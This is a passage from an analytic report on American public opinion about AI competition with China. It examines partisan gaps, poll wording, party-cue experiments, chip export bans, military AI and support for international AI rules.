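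The "biggest enemy" polls do name the parties, but people can choose an enemy because it affects them more often, not because they would rather live under the alternative. A voter who calls Democrats the country's biggest enemy may be thinking of taxes and schools, which a Democratic government can change and China can't. That doesn't mean he would prefer China to have the most powerful AI. The question is also an easy way to insult the other side just before an election. Pew's figures on regulation are more relevant to AI. In them, Democrats distrusted China more than their own country under Trump, which suggests that many people still consider the rival worse.

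Some voters may think the threats from China and from the opposing party are connected. A Republican who believes that Democrats would let China catch up has two reasons to oppose them, and a Democrat may think Trump's chip sales let China catch up. Politicians also argue that party conflict itself makes the country's rivals bolder. Myrick and Wang tested this in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (2024) with a sample of 2,046 Chinese adults, half of whom were given passages about extreme polarization in the United States. Reading the passages didn't make people favor a more assertive Chinese foreign policy or think the United States was weaker.

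Myrick and Wang also looked at how eight rival governments behaved after the attack on the Capitol. Hostility rose slightly, mostly through mocking or critical statements, and the increase disappeared within two weeks. This is evidence against the idea that party conflict immediately makes rivals more aggressive. It doesn't show whether one party's policies would help China in AI, which a voter comparing the two threats would need to know.

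### Three Democrats and four outcomes

Suppose either party could govern and either country could lead in AI. Three Democrats, Grace, Owen and Tessa, each rate the four possible outcomes from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (ideal).

| | Grace | Owen | Tessa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats govern, the U.S. leads | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Republicans govern, the U.S. leads | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Democrats govern, China leads | 5 | 3 | 5 |
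| Republicans govern, China leads | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Grace and Owen both want America to lead in AI, worry about China leading, and trust Democrats more on AI. They therefore agree on the best and worst outcomes, and could give identical answers in every poll described so far. But if they had to choose between Democrats governing with China ahead and Republicans governing with America ahead, Grace would choose the Democrats and Owen would choose the American lead.

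These two outcomes matter most because they make a person choose between party and country. Call the four ratings, from top to bottom, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Having one's own party in power adds *a* − *b* if America leads and *c* − *d* if China does. An American lead adds *a* − *c* under Democrats and *b* − *d* under Republicans. Averaging each pair and subtracting gives:

((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*))/2 − ((*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*))/2 = *c* − *b*

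The difference between the two middle ratings measures how much more party matters than country. It is 5 − 4 = 1 for Grace, to whom party matters slightly more, and 3 − 6 = −3 for Owen, to whom country matters much more.

Tessa wants America to lead if Democrats govern, but if Republicans govern she would rather China led, because she fears what Republicans would do at home with the most powerful AI. If Pew asked her during a Republican presidency how important an American lead is, she might say "not at all", just as Priya would, even though Tessa cares a great deal who leads and Priya doesn't. Some of the Democrats who told Pew in 2026 that an American lead was unimportant may have been like Tessa, but nobody has asked the question that would identify them.

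A pollster could ask Democrats whether they would prefer, for the next ten years, a Republican government with America ahead in AI or a Democratic government with China ahead. Republicans would get the same question with the parties reversed. A Republican who hates the thought of a Chinese lead would have to decide whether he hates it more than ten years of Democratic government.

The question needs to give both outcomes the same duration. Otherwise some people will compare four years of a government they dislike with a Chinese lead they imagine lasting forever. The NBC and Fox polls show why the question should also let people say they could accept both outcomes or neither.

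People might still use the question to insult the opposing party. To reduce that temptation, the pollster could show each respondent one of the four outcomes, chosen at random, and ask how acceptable it is. In a survey of 2,000 adults that included 800 Democrats, about 200 Democrats would rate each outcome. If their ratings had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the margin of error for the gap between two outcomes would be 1.96 × 3 × √(2/200), or about 0.6 points. The pollster could therefore detect a one-point preference like Grace's if it were typical of Democrats.

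Ratings of this kind would still not show what people fear about the opposing party. A pollster could find out by describing one use of AI, such as choosing whose tax returns to audit, and randomly varying whether a Republican or a Democratic administration runs it. People who object to the system itself would reject it under either party, while those who object to who controls it would reject it only under the opposing party.

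## Does party loyalty cause these attitudes?

Party loyalty probably causes part of the gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI, but nobody seems to have tested this directly on the AI race. The experiments on AI don't mention the parties, and the experiments that name a party are about China's power in general. The parties' views of AI moved in opposite directions around the time Trump returned to office, which suggests that party loyalty plays a role but has other possible explanations.

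### Four explanations for a party gap

At least four things could make Republicans keener than Democrats on an American lead.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Following leaders | People adopt the position of a politician they trust | The gap opens after leaders take clear positions, and naming a leader in an experiment widens it |
| Reacting to who is president | People are more comfortable with AI when their own party governs | The gap shifts when the White House changes hands, most of all on questions about the government |
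| Older views | Republicans were already more hostile to China and to regulation | The gap is older than the political argument about AI, and it shrinks among people who agree about China and regulation |
| Age and sex | Republicans are older and more often men | The gap disappears among people of the same age and sex, and it changes slowly |

These explanations overlap, and several could be true at once. A Democrat who loses confidence in the government's AI policy after Trump takes office may simply dislike the new policy. Older views may also come from earlier party cues. Republicans' alarm about China rose sharply during Trump's trade war, so a Republican who wants to beat China in AI may be following Trump even if he has never heard Trump mention AI.

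### How the parties' concern about AI has changed

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table shows the shares who said it did. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say so in 2021 and 2023. Anderson and Bishop report that the Republican share then fell by 9 points. The first two Republican figures in the table are derived from these differences.

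| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and leaners | about 46% | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats and leaners | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 50% |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by a similar amount in both parties. A Democrat was president throughout, and the most likely reason for the rise is the release of ChatGPT during that period. After 2023 the parties moved in opposite directions, and the Republican lead in concern disappeared. This wasn't visible in the national total because the two changes nearly cancelled out. The total was back at 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

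By September 2026 Democrats were more worried than Republicans on at least one question. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The 1-point gap from fifteen months earlier was on a different question, so the gap didn't necessarily grow by 21 points. Two people can be equally nervous about AI in their daily lives but disagree about whether the country should slow down, especially if only one of them is thinking about China.

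Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February 2026 that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. The second explanation predicts this reversal, since the question is about a government whose controlling party had changed.

Republicans and Democrats have also come to see AI companies differently. Axios reports that in 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation, the difference was 12 points. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Forty-four percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

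### Why the timing suggests a cause without proving one

Age and basic views of regulation can't easily explain changes this fast, since Republicans didn't become much younger between 2023 and 2025 and people's basic views of regulation rarely shift in two years. Something that happened in that period must have affected the parties differently, and Trump's return to office is an obvious candidate.

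But in the same two years, more people used chatbots at work, technology executives became friendlier with Republicans, and companies began to talk openly about replacing staff. Any of these could have reassured Republicans or worried Democrats even if Trump had said nothing. Because the party figures cover only 2023 and 2025, they also don't show whether Republican concern fell before or after the 2024 election. And this change of president is only one example. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and the parties' concern about AI shifts back, the evidence for the second explanation will be much stronger.

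Republicans have also moved away from their leaders' position on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people in February to March and June to July 2026 and asked whether they supported new data centers in their area. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39 to 54 percent, even though the White House wanted data centers built faster. With about 500 Republicans in the survey, that rise is too large to be chance. Among Democrats, opposition rose from 57 to 69 percent. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* found that Trump's voters in Republican states would oppose Republican candidates who wanted to speed AI up.

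People may follow their leaders on distant matters, such as competition with China, but trust their own judgment on local ones, such as a building down the road. That would fit both sets of results, though nobody has tested it.

Anthropic's reputation is harder to interpret. Axios reports a party gap of just 1 point for the company, even though it angered the Trump administration early in 2026 by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If Republicans took their opinions of AI companies from Trump, the dispute should have turned them against Anthropic. Most people may never have heard of it. Or it may have kept Anthropic from gaining the extra Republican goodwill that OpenAI gained, in which case the small gap would be a sign that people do follow Trump.

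### Age, sex and ideology

Age explains little of the party difference in concern about AI, because concern no longer differs much between age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, about the same share as among people in their thirties and forties and those 65 and over.

Axios's figures offer little support for its suggestion that young people's fear of losing entry-level jobs explains part of the Democratic shift. Forty-two percent of Gen Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 37 percent of baby boomers. The party gap on a similar question was wider, at 8 points (40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans).

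Sex explains even less of the party gap. Men were 14 points more likely than women to tell Pew that an American lead in AI was extremely or very important. If women made up 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans, that difference would account for 1.4 points (0.10 × 14) of the 20-point party gap that Pew found.

Eichen, Theodoridis and other political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found in April 2025 that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Party had no significant effect on this view when they compared people of the same race, education, gender, income, ideology and age.

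This could mean that the 12-point gap reflects people's general beliefs about government, as the third explanation predicts. But holding ideology constant may remove some of the effect of party loyalty. Suppose Dale joined the Republican Party because his family and friends were Republicans, then picked up its dislike of regulation. Comparing him with an equally conservative Democrat treats that dislike as a separate cause, even though he got it from his party. The result could also be non-significant because the effect is real but too small for the survey to detect.

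*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found across several countries that people's views on AI rules depend more on how risky they think AI is than on their ideology. This finding has a similar problem, because people may get their sense of the risk from politicians they trust.

A correlation between the views of voters and party leaders doesn't show which group influenced the other. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Democratic Party in the United States and the Green Party in Germany were especially likely to want AI systems to moderate their output, for instance for safety or to reduce bias. The study treats this as a sign that party leaders shape opinion, since they express the same view, but the leaders could equally be saying what their voters already think.

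### Testing messages about the race

The clearest randomized test of race messages is old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, two researchers of AI policy, ran it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. As *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

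- a "pro-nationalist" article, quoting a senior National Security Council official, which said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- an article quoting Elon Musk, which warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- an article quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, which gave the same warning and appealed to the good of all humanity

Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some US advantages.

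Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent but did little to increase agreement with cooperation. The nationalist article changed neither answer much, perhaps because everyone, including the comparison group, had already read that a race was under way.

The single effect could be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Another reason for doubt is that Hawking's article contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect.

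Still, Zhang and Dafoe's experiment gives a reason for caution about the poll by America's New Majority Project, in which support for limiting AI fell after a warning about China. The experiment had a comparison group, which the poll lacked, and the nationalist article had almost no effect. But the experiment is too old to show that the poll's result was wrong, because in 2018 few people had used a chatbot and fewer Americans considered China a critical threat than when the poll was taken.

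None of the articles carried a party label. Repeating the experiment without party cues would be hard today, because Musk spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024 and readers would now connect his warning about war with party politics.

### A politician without a party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026) tested what happens when a politician takes a side on AI. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 of them read no message. The rest read a statement by a made-up politician with no party, who said that AI and automation would create jobs, would destroy them, or might do either. These respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing.

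Among people given no statement from a politician, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People moved slightly toward the politician's position, but the effects were gone when the team surveyed 2,991 of them again about two months later.

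The researchers also asked people whether they would sign a petition in favor of AI, against it, or in between. Of those who had read no statement, 45 percent were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that share by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Only about 3 percent of the whole sample actually signed. People whose existing opinions contradicted the statement they read moved most, which brought the two sides closer.

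Battiston and colleagues conclude from this that parties have little to gain from making AI a dividing issue. A politician who campaigns on it attracts few passionate supporters and may put some people off.

Their experiment explains why parties were slow to fight over AI, but it offers little evidence about what happens once they do. The researchers measure "polarization" by how often people choose the petitions for and against AI over the balanced one, not by the gap between parties. Voters also usually know a politician's party, which may be the main reason they listen. Finally, the statements were about jobs, and voters may react differently to a warning about China.

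The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or by country, but a comparison of American Republicans and Democrats would have been imprecise. If 40 percent of the 3,979 Americans belonged to each party, the margin of error for the difference between the parties' reactions to a statement would be about 9 points, larger than any overall effect.

### Adding a party's name

Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, came close to testing a party cue on AI in a December 2025 poll. The group first asked about a bill in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, without saying who was behind it. Thirty percent of Democrats sided with the bill and 57 percent were against it. Two questions later, the group told 747 Democrats that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress, then asked what Democratic leaders should do. Fourteen percent said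 the leaders should support it, and 71 percent said they should oppose it.

Trump's name may have halved support for the bill among Democrats. But the second question was about what party leaders should do, and a Democrat who mildly likes the bill may still want the party to fight Trump over it. The same people also answered both questions, and in between they said whether a member of Congress who supported the bill would lose their vote.

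The Institute for Family Studies credited its messages to real people. Voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants to restrict AI, than with one by Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies. The statements differed, so voters may have preferred what Hawley said regardless of who said it.

Researchers have properly tested the effect of naming a party in messages about the threat from China. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) discusses Rachel Myrick's book on how party conflict affects foreign policy. In June 2019, Myrick tested the old idea that a common enemy unites a country. A fifth of the 2,500 American adults in her experiment read nothing, and the rest read a summary of real intelligence findings about China's spying, cyberattacks and military growth. Half of the readers learned that the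 findings came from nonpartisan experts, and half that they came from the Trump administration.

When the experts were the source, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in seeing China as a threat was about a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When Trump's administration was the source, the gap was twice as large as among people who had read nothing, because Republicans became more worried about China and Democrats didn't change their minds. Neither version made people significantly warmer toward the opposing party.

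This is the best evidence that a party cue can create a gap over a rival country, because the only difference between the two versions was the source. A repeat of the experiment in September 2023, with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, added a version in which the warning came from Joe Biden's administration. But this time both parties became more supportive of tough policies toward China, whoever gave the warning. Attributing the warning to Biden's administration narrowed the gap over restricting scientific exchange with China, because it moved Democrats more than Republicans. As in 2019, the warning did not reduce dislike of the opposing party.

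The most likely reason for the change is that leaders of both parties were describing China as a threat by 2023, so people no longer had reason to disbelieve the claim just because the other party made it. Trump was also out of office in 2023, which may have made his name less provocative.

In a third experiment a month later, in October 2023, bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, gave 3,281 adults a similar warning from a nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank, then asked about restrictions on freedom. One result resembles the effect of a party cue. On a seven-point scale, Republicans were 0.64 points more willing than Democrats to back a politician who would ban some social media platforms for national security, but the difference was only 0.20 points when the think tank leaned Democratic. Most of the other results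 showed no such effect, or one in an unexpected direction. As bin Oslan notes, a think tank is a much weaker cue than a president.

In late 2026, as in 2023, leaders of both parties want to keep China from getting ahead in AI, so a Democrat who hears Trump warn about Chinese AI may well agree. But the leaders disagree about what the country should give up to stay ahead, and Trump, who is president as he was in 2019, is identified with one side of that dispute. Mentioning him is therefore more likely to divide people over safety rules than over whether a Chinese lead would be bad.

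### How state legislators came to disagree

Voters can follow their leaders only after the leaders have taken sides. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied a period when most leaders hadn't. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received 129 responses, about 84 from Republicans and 43 from Democrats.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
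|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The legislators seemed to agree that AI was risky and to disagree about who should control it and whether the police and army should have it. The evidence of disagreement is strong despite the small sample, since the gap on weapons is 36 points with a margin of error of about 17. The agreement is less certain because, with so few Democrats in the sample, a measured gap of 6 points on ethical risks could mean a true gap of more than 20.

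Jacobson and colleagues also studied the debates that led to four state laws. They found that an AI bill could become partisan because of how its supporters described the problem, what the bill required, who spoke for it, or which older political argument it resembled.

In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor first presented it partly as a protection against racial bias, and other Republicans objected. He then stressed openness instead and dropped the requirement that the software be free of bias. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would judge their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race drew Republican opposition.

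Insurers and civil rights groups took opposite sides on a 2021 Colorado bill about AI in insurance pricing, which passed on party lines. The next year, some of the same Republicans voted for limits on facial recognition, after six academics had spoken in favor of the limits and only two witnesses had spoken against them.

Republicans and Democrats therefore disagreed about AI whenever a bill touched on something they already disagreed about. The same may happen with the AI race. A question about China and military strength makes AI a defense issue, and legislators already disagreed by party about AI weapons before ChatGPT existed. That earlier disagreement supports the third explanation, since Trump had said little about AI at that point. But the study covers only bills that became law, and the 2 percent of legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

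### Is opinion still unformed?

Some evidence suggests that most people haven't formed a view on AI, either on their own or by following their party. Sanders and Schneier wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) that few leaders were taking a strong stand on AI. Republicans and Democrats often agree about a specific rule after hearing arguments from both sides. The University of Maryland found that 77 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats wanted companies to tell the government, if asked, how they had trained AI that makes decisions about people. Overall support was 74 percent, compared with 72 percent in 2024, so the change of president seems to have made little difference.

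Opinion on the race itself looks especially unsettled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 what effect AI would have on American competition with China, and 30 percent of respondents weren't sure. Only 9 percent were unsure about its effect on the country as a whole. Forty-seven percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans expected a bad effect on competition with China, a gap that could be due to chance. Some who expected a bad effect may have meant that China would win, and others that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

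Other researchers think voters are already sorting themselves by party over AI. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, with two colleagues, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would gain and lose from AI, then grouped people who gave similar answers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the four groups ranged from people who expected AI to help workers and lower prices to people who expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. These beliefs already followed party lines. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, while the optimists preferred helping workers adapt.

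Borwein and colleagues measured which beliefs go together, while Battiston's team measured how people respond to a politician's message, so their results don't really contradict each other. Voters in different parties can hold different beliefs about AI and still care too little about it for the issue to be worth a politician's time.

The Annenberg interviews also show that people's opinions about AI aren't random. Among those who gave an opinion both times, answers about AI's effect on the country, given four months apart, had a correlation of 0.64. A correlation of 0 would mean the first answer didn't help predict the second, and 1 would mean everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people changed their answers somewhat, but those who started out more optimistic than others mostly remained so.

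Party sorting seems to have gone much further on questions about the government or about beating another country than on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm the country, a gap of 5 points. But 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it, a gap of 22 points.

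Many people are unsure about competition with China, so party leaders could still widen the partisan gap. How much they can widen it depends on how closely those people follow politics. Those who ignore politics will probably miss what Trump says about AI, while those who follow the news and are still undecided could be persuaded by it.

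## Support for competitive and cooperative AI policy

Many Americans want to keep advanced chips away from China and also want their president to make deals with it. Support for competitive policies is a poor predictor of support for cooperative ones, although Republicans lean more toward competition and Democrats more toward cooperation.

### Are competition and cooperation opposites?

If wanting to beat China in AI and wanting to work with it were opposite ends of a single scale, the correlation between support for the two would be close to −1.

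In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the correlation between support for investing in military AI and support for cooperating with China was −0.05. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that people, on average, weakly agreed with both. Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment. The near-zero correlation means that people who didn't want cooperation were hardly more supportive of investment than those who did.

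The true relationship between support for the two policies may be somewhat more negative, because some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads out, which makes opposed policies look more compatible than they are. People who had read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could end in war were more likely to treat the two policies as mutually exclusive, so the policies may seem compatible mainly to people who haven't heard that one could undermine the other.

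More recent polling also shows support for both competition and cooperation with China. In May 2026, 91 percent of the voters American Compass surveyed wanted to stop at least some sales of AI chips to China, and 66 percent wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, so at least 57 percent wanted both. Among Democrats, 88 percent wanted to stop some chip sales and 57 percent wanted to encourage Chinese companies to build factories in the United States, so at least 45 percent wanted both.

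People can support trade with China and oppose selling it the best AI chips without contradiction. A soybean farmer, for example, might want China to buy her crop again but think that selling it those chips is reckless.

### Banning chip exports

American Compass found that 58 percent of voters wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China. Before choosing between selling chips and prohibiting their sale, respondents read that the United States was "far ahead of China" in advanced chips, followed by an argument for each side. Supporters of sales say that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market, giving the United States a strategic advantage. Opponents say that the United States should keep the biggest possible lead, and that China would never let an American company control its market.

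The second part offered a compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. People who had chosen to sell decided between selling the most advanced chips and selling only less advanced ones, while those who had chosen to prohibit sales decided between allowing less advanced chips and allowing none. American Compass combined the answers into three groups.

| | Sell the most advanced chips | Sell only less advanced chips | Ban all sales |
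|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Democrats | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| Independents | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Republicans | about 4% | 29% | 67% |
| Boomers | about 6% | 25% | 69% |
| Gen Z | 12% | 49% | 39% |

(The "about" figures are what remains after the other answers.)

This design probably favors a total ban over the compromise. Respondents took a side before they saw the compromise, so someone who had just said "prohibit" had to soften that answer to choose it. Neither part of the question offered "not sure", although 15 percent of the same voters weren't sure how important it was to win the AI race. Respondents also read that selling older chips would force China to develop its own as quickly as possible. A total ban would put at least as much pressure on China to do so, but the question presented this pressure only as a drawback of the compromise.

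American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, so it had an interest in the result. Its report presents the chip question last, after questions about the Communist Party's control of Chinese companies and the dangers of Chinese AI. If respondents answered in that order, they had just been thinking about threats from China.

None of this could easily explain why only 9 percent wanted to sell the most advanced chips. Opposition to those sales is widespread in both parties, but the share who want a total ban could be well below 58 percent if a pollster listed all three options at once.

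Republicans were 17 points more likely than Democrats to want a total ban, a gap too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The parties were closer on selling the most advanced chips, which about 96 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats opposed. The AI Policy Institute found a similar gap in June 2026, when 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware.

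Loyalty to Trump can't easily explain Republican support for a ban, since his administration has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. But American Compass's chip question didn't mention him, and fewer Republicans might have chosen a ban if it had described his policy.

Only 39 percent of Democrats called winning the AI race even somewhat important, so at least 11 percent must have wanted a total ban without considering winning important.

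### Using AI in the military

Support for military AI depends more on what people think of AI than on how willing they are to use force. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, including 1,000 Americans. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the defense system lowest.

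The researchers measured *hawkishness*, or willingness to use military force, with four statements, including one that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. They then estimated how each attitude related to support for military AI, holding the others constant.

| One more point on | Change in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness | +0.17 |
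| Confidence in international rules and institutions | +0.10 |
| Belief that AI is risky for society | +0.10 |
| Moral opposition to machines that kill on their own | −0.01 |

These are averages across the nine countries. The most hawkish people (7 on the scale) would rate military AI about 1 point higher than the least hawkish (1 on the scale), since 6 × 0.17 ≈ 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest believers in AI's benefits would be 2.7 points. Someone who is not hawkish but believes strongly in AI's benefits could therefore be more comfortable with military AI than a hawkish person who sees no benefit in the technology.

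People with more confidence in international rules were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who think international institutions are failing would see a greater need for military technology. The result is also evidence against treating competition and cooperation as opposite ends of one scale, because people who believe in cooperation should then be warier of military AI.

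People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers suggest could reflect a belief that other countries are building military AI regardless. But this link may be an artifact. Some respondents may give high ratings to whatever they read, which would create small positive links between unrelated answers. The finding on hawkishness is less vulnerable to this problem because one of the four statements used to measure hawkishness was that force is never justified, and agreeing with it lowered a person's score.

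Trust in China had no clear relationship with support for military AI in any of the nine countries. In the United States, people who trusted their own country to behave responsibly were slightly more supportive. Perhaps they see AI as another way for a well-meaning country to act abroad.

The researchers didn't include party identity in their model, and they asked whether uses of AI were appropriate, not whether a country should build more AI systems than a rival. Hawkishness could explain part of the gap between Republicans and Democrats on competitive AI policy, but this study doesn't show that it does.

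### Working with China

Three polls from 2026 found majorities for cooperating with China in general. None of the questions mentioned AI.

| Poll | Cooperative option | Competitive option | Chose cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way, May | Work with China where interests align | Try to stop China at every turn | 69% |
| American Compass, May | Seek a deal that increases economic cooperation | Take a hard line that separates the two economies | 66% |
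| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, July | Friendly cooperation and engagement | Actively limit the growth of China's power | 57% |

Support for cooperation was lowest in the poll that offered the mildest alternative to it. Few people want to fight China over everything, and a voter who wants to beat it in AI but work with it against fentanyl smuggling would naturally choose Third Way's first option. The question doesn't measure whether people think the two countries' interests align on AI.

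*Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,000 registered voters by Third Way, a center-left think tank. The majority who favored cooperation with China crossed party lines and was more than double the share who had said something similar three years earlier. Voters wanted cooperation to bring concrete benefits, such as secure jobs and supply chains. Their leading worries about the relationship were cyberattacks and economic dependence.

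American Compass asked its question the week before Trump traveled to Beijing to meet Xi. Only 12 percent of voters wanted him to take a hard line, and 22 percent weren't sure. The think tank also grouped voters by how many confrontational answers they gave to three earlier questions, on whether China was a rival or an adversary, whether to block investment by Chinese companies, and whether to restrict chip sales. It called the 39 percent who gave three such answers "strong hawks". Even in that group, 55 percent wanted a deal and 24 percent wanted a hard line.

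About one voter in five is therefore a strong hawk who wants a deal (0.39 × 55 ≈ 21 percent). The word "deal" probably raised support among hawks, who can imagine Trump winning one on American terms. The question also named Trump, which may have increased support among Republicans who trust him to negotiate. American Compass published the answers by hawkishness rather than by party, so the size of that effect is unknown.

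In the Chicago Council's *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, Kafura (2026) reports that 72 percent of liberal Democrats and 64 percent of other Democrats favored cooperation and engagement with China. Among Republicans, 63 percent of MAGA supporters wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of the rest favored cooperation.

Since 61 percent of Republicans in that survey supported MAGA, roughly 44 percent of all Republicans must have favored cooperation. A year earlier, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 33 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats favored it. The party gap therefore shrank from 33 points to about 24, mostly because Republican support rose.

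### National or international AI rules

Americans show no clear preference between national and international rules for AI. The evidence comes from the conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which two political scientists ran in seven countries in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 people from online panels, including 2,012 Americans. Each person went through the same steps:

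1. They read a short, balanced account of what AI could do for good and ill in one area: the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. They saw two made-up proposals for regulating AI in that area. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply at either the national or the international level.
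3. They chose the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.
4. They judged three pairs of proposals in each area, nine pairs in all.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They chose international rules over national ones by only about 3 points.

Those gaps understate people's preferences because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs, so the aim couldn't affect the choice in those pairs. In the other 57 percent, the safety proposal must have won by about 12 / 0.57 ≈ 21 points, or roughly 61 percent to 39. By the same calculation, international rules beat national ones by about 53 percent to 47.

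Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation and favored government over technology firms. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, even for warfare, where support for international rules was strongest in most other countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones.

The American result could hide a party split. If Democrats preferred international rules by 5 points and Republicans preferred national rules by 5 points, the average would be close to zero. The researchers found little difference between people on the political left and right across all seven countries, but they defined left and right by views on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. That measure leaves out views on China and on sharing power with other countries, which also divide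 American partisans.

People who thought their country should work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, preferred international AI rules. Those who disagreed had almost no preference between international and national rules. These results are also averages across the seven countries.

Opinions on the question seem weakly held. People favored international rules by about 3 points more in the last of the three areas they judged than in the first. That change is about as large as the overall preference. Thinking about AI for a few minutes may have made some people more internationalist.

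"International" also needn't include China. Some Americans who chose international rules may have been imagining an agreement with Britain and Japan.

### Treaties and trust in China

In a survey by CISSM, a center at the University of Maryland, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats favored a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons and have an international agency enforce the ban. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024, but it was above 70 percent in both the most Republican and the most Democratic states.

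The AI Policy Institute's poll showed lower support for shared safety standards that China might ignore. Most Americans expect China to cheat. An older poll by America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, with distrust at 82 percent among Republicans and 66 percent among Democrats. Naming the Communist Party rather than China probably increased distrust, but seems unlikely to explain a majority this large.

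People can distrust China and still support a treaty with it. If these figures still apply, at least 57 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats distrust China to keep an AI agreement but support the weapons treaty. This calculation is rough because it combines separate surveys about different agreements. One likely reason for the overlap is the enforcement agency, since people who expect cheating have more reason to want inspectors.

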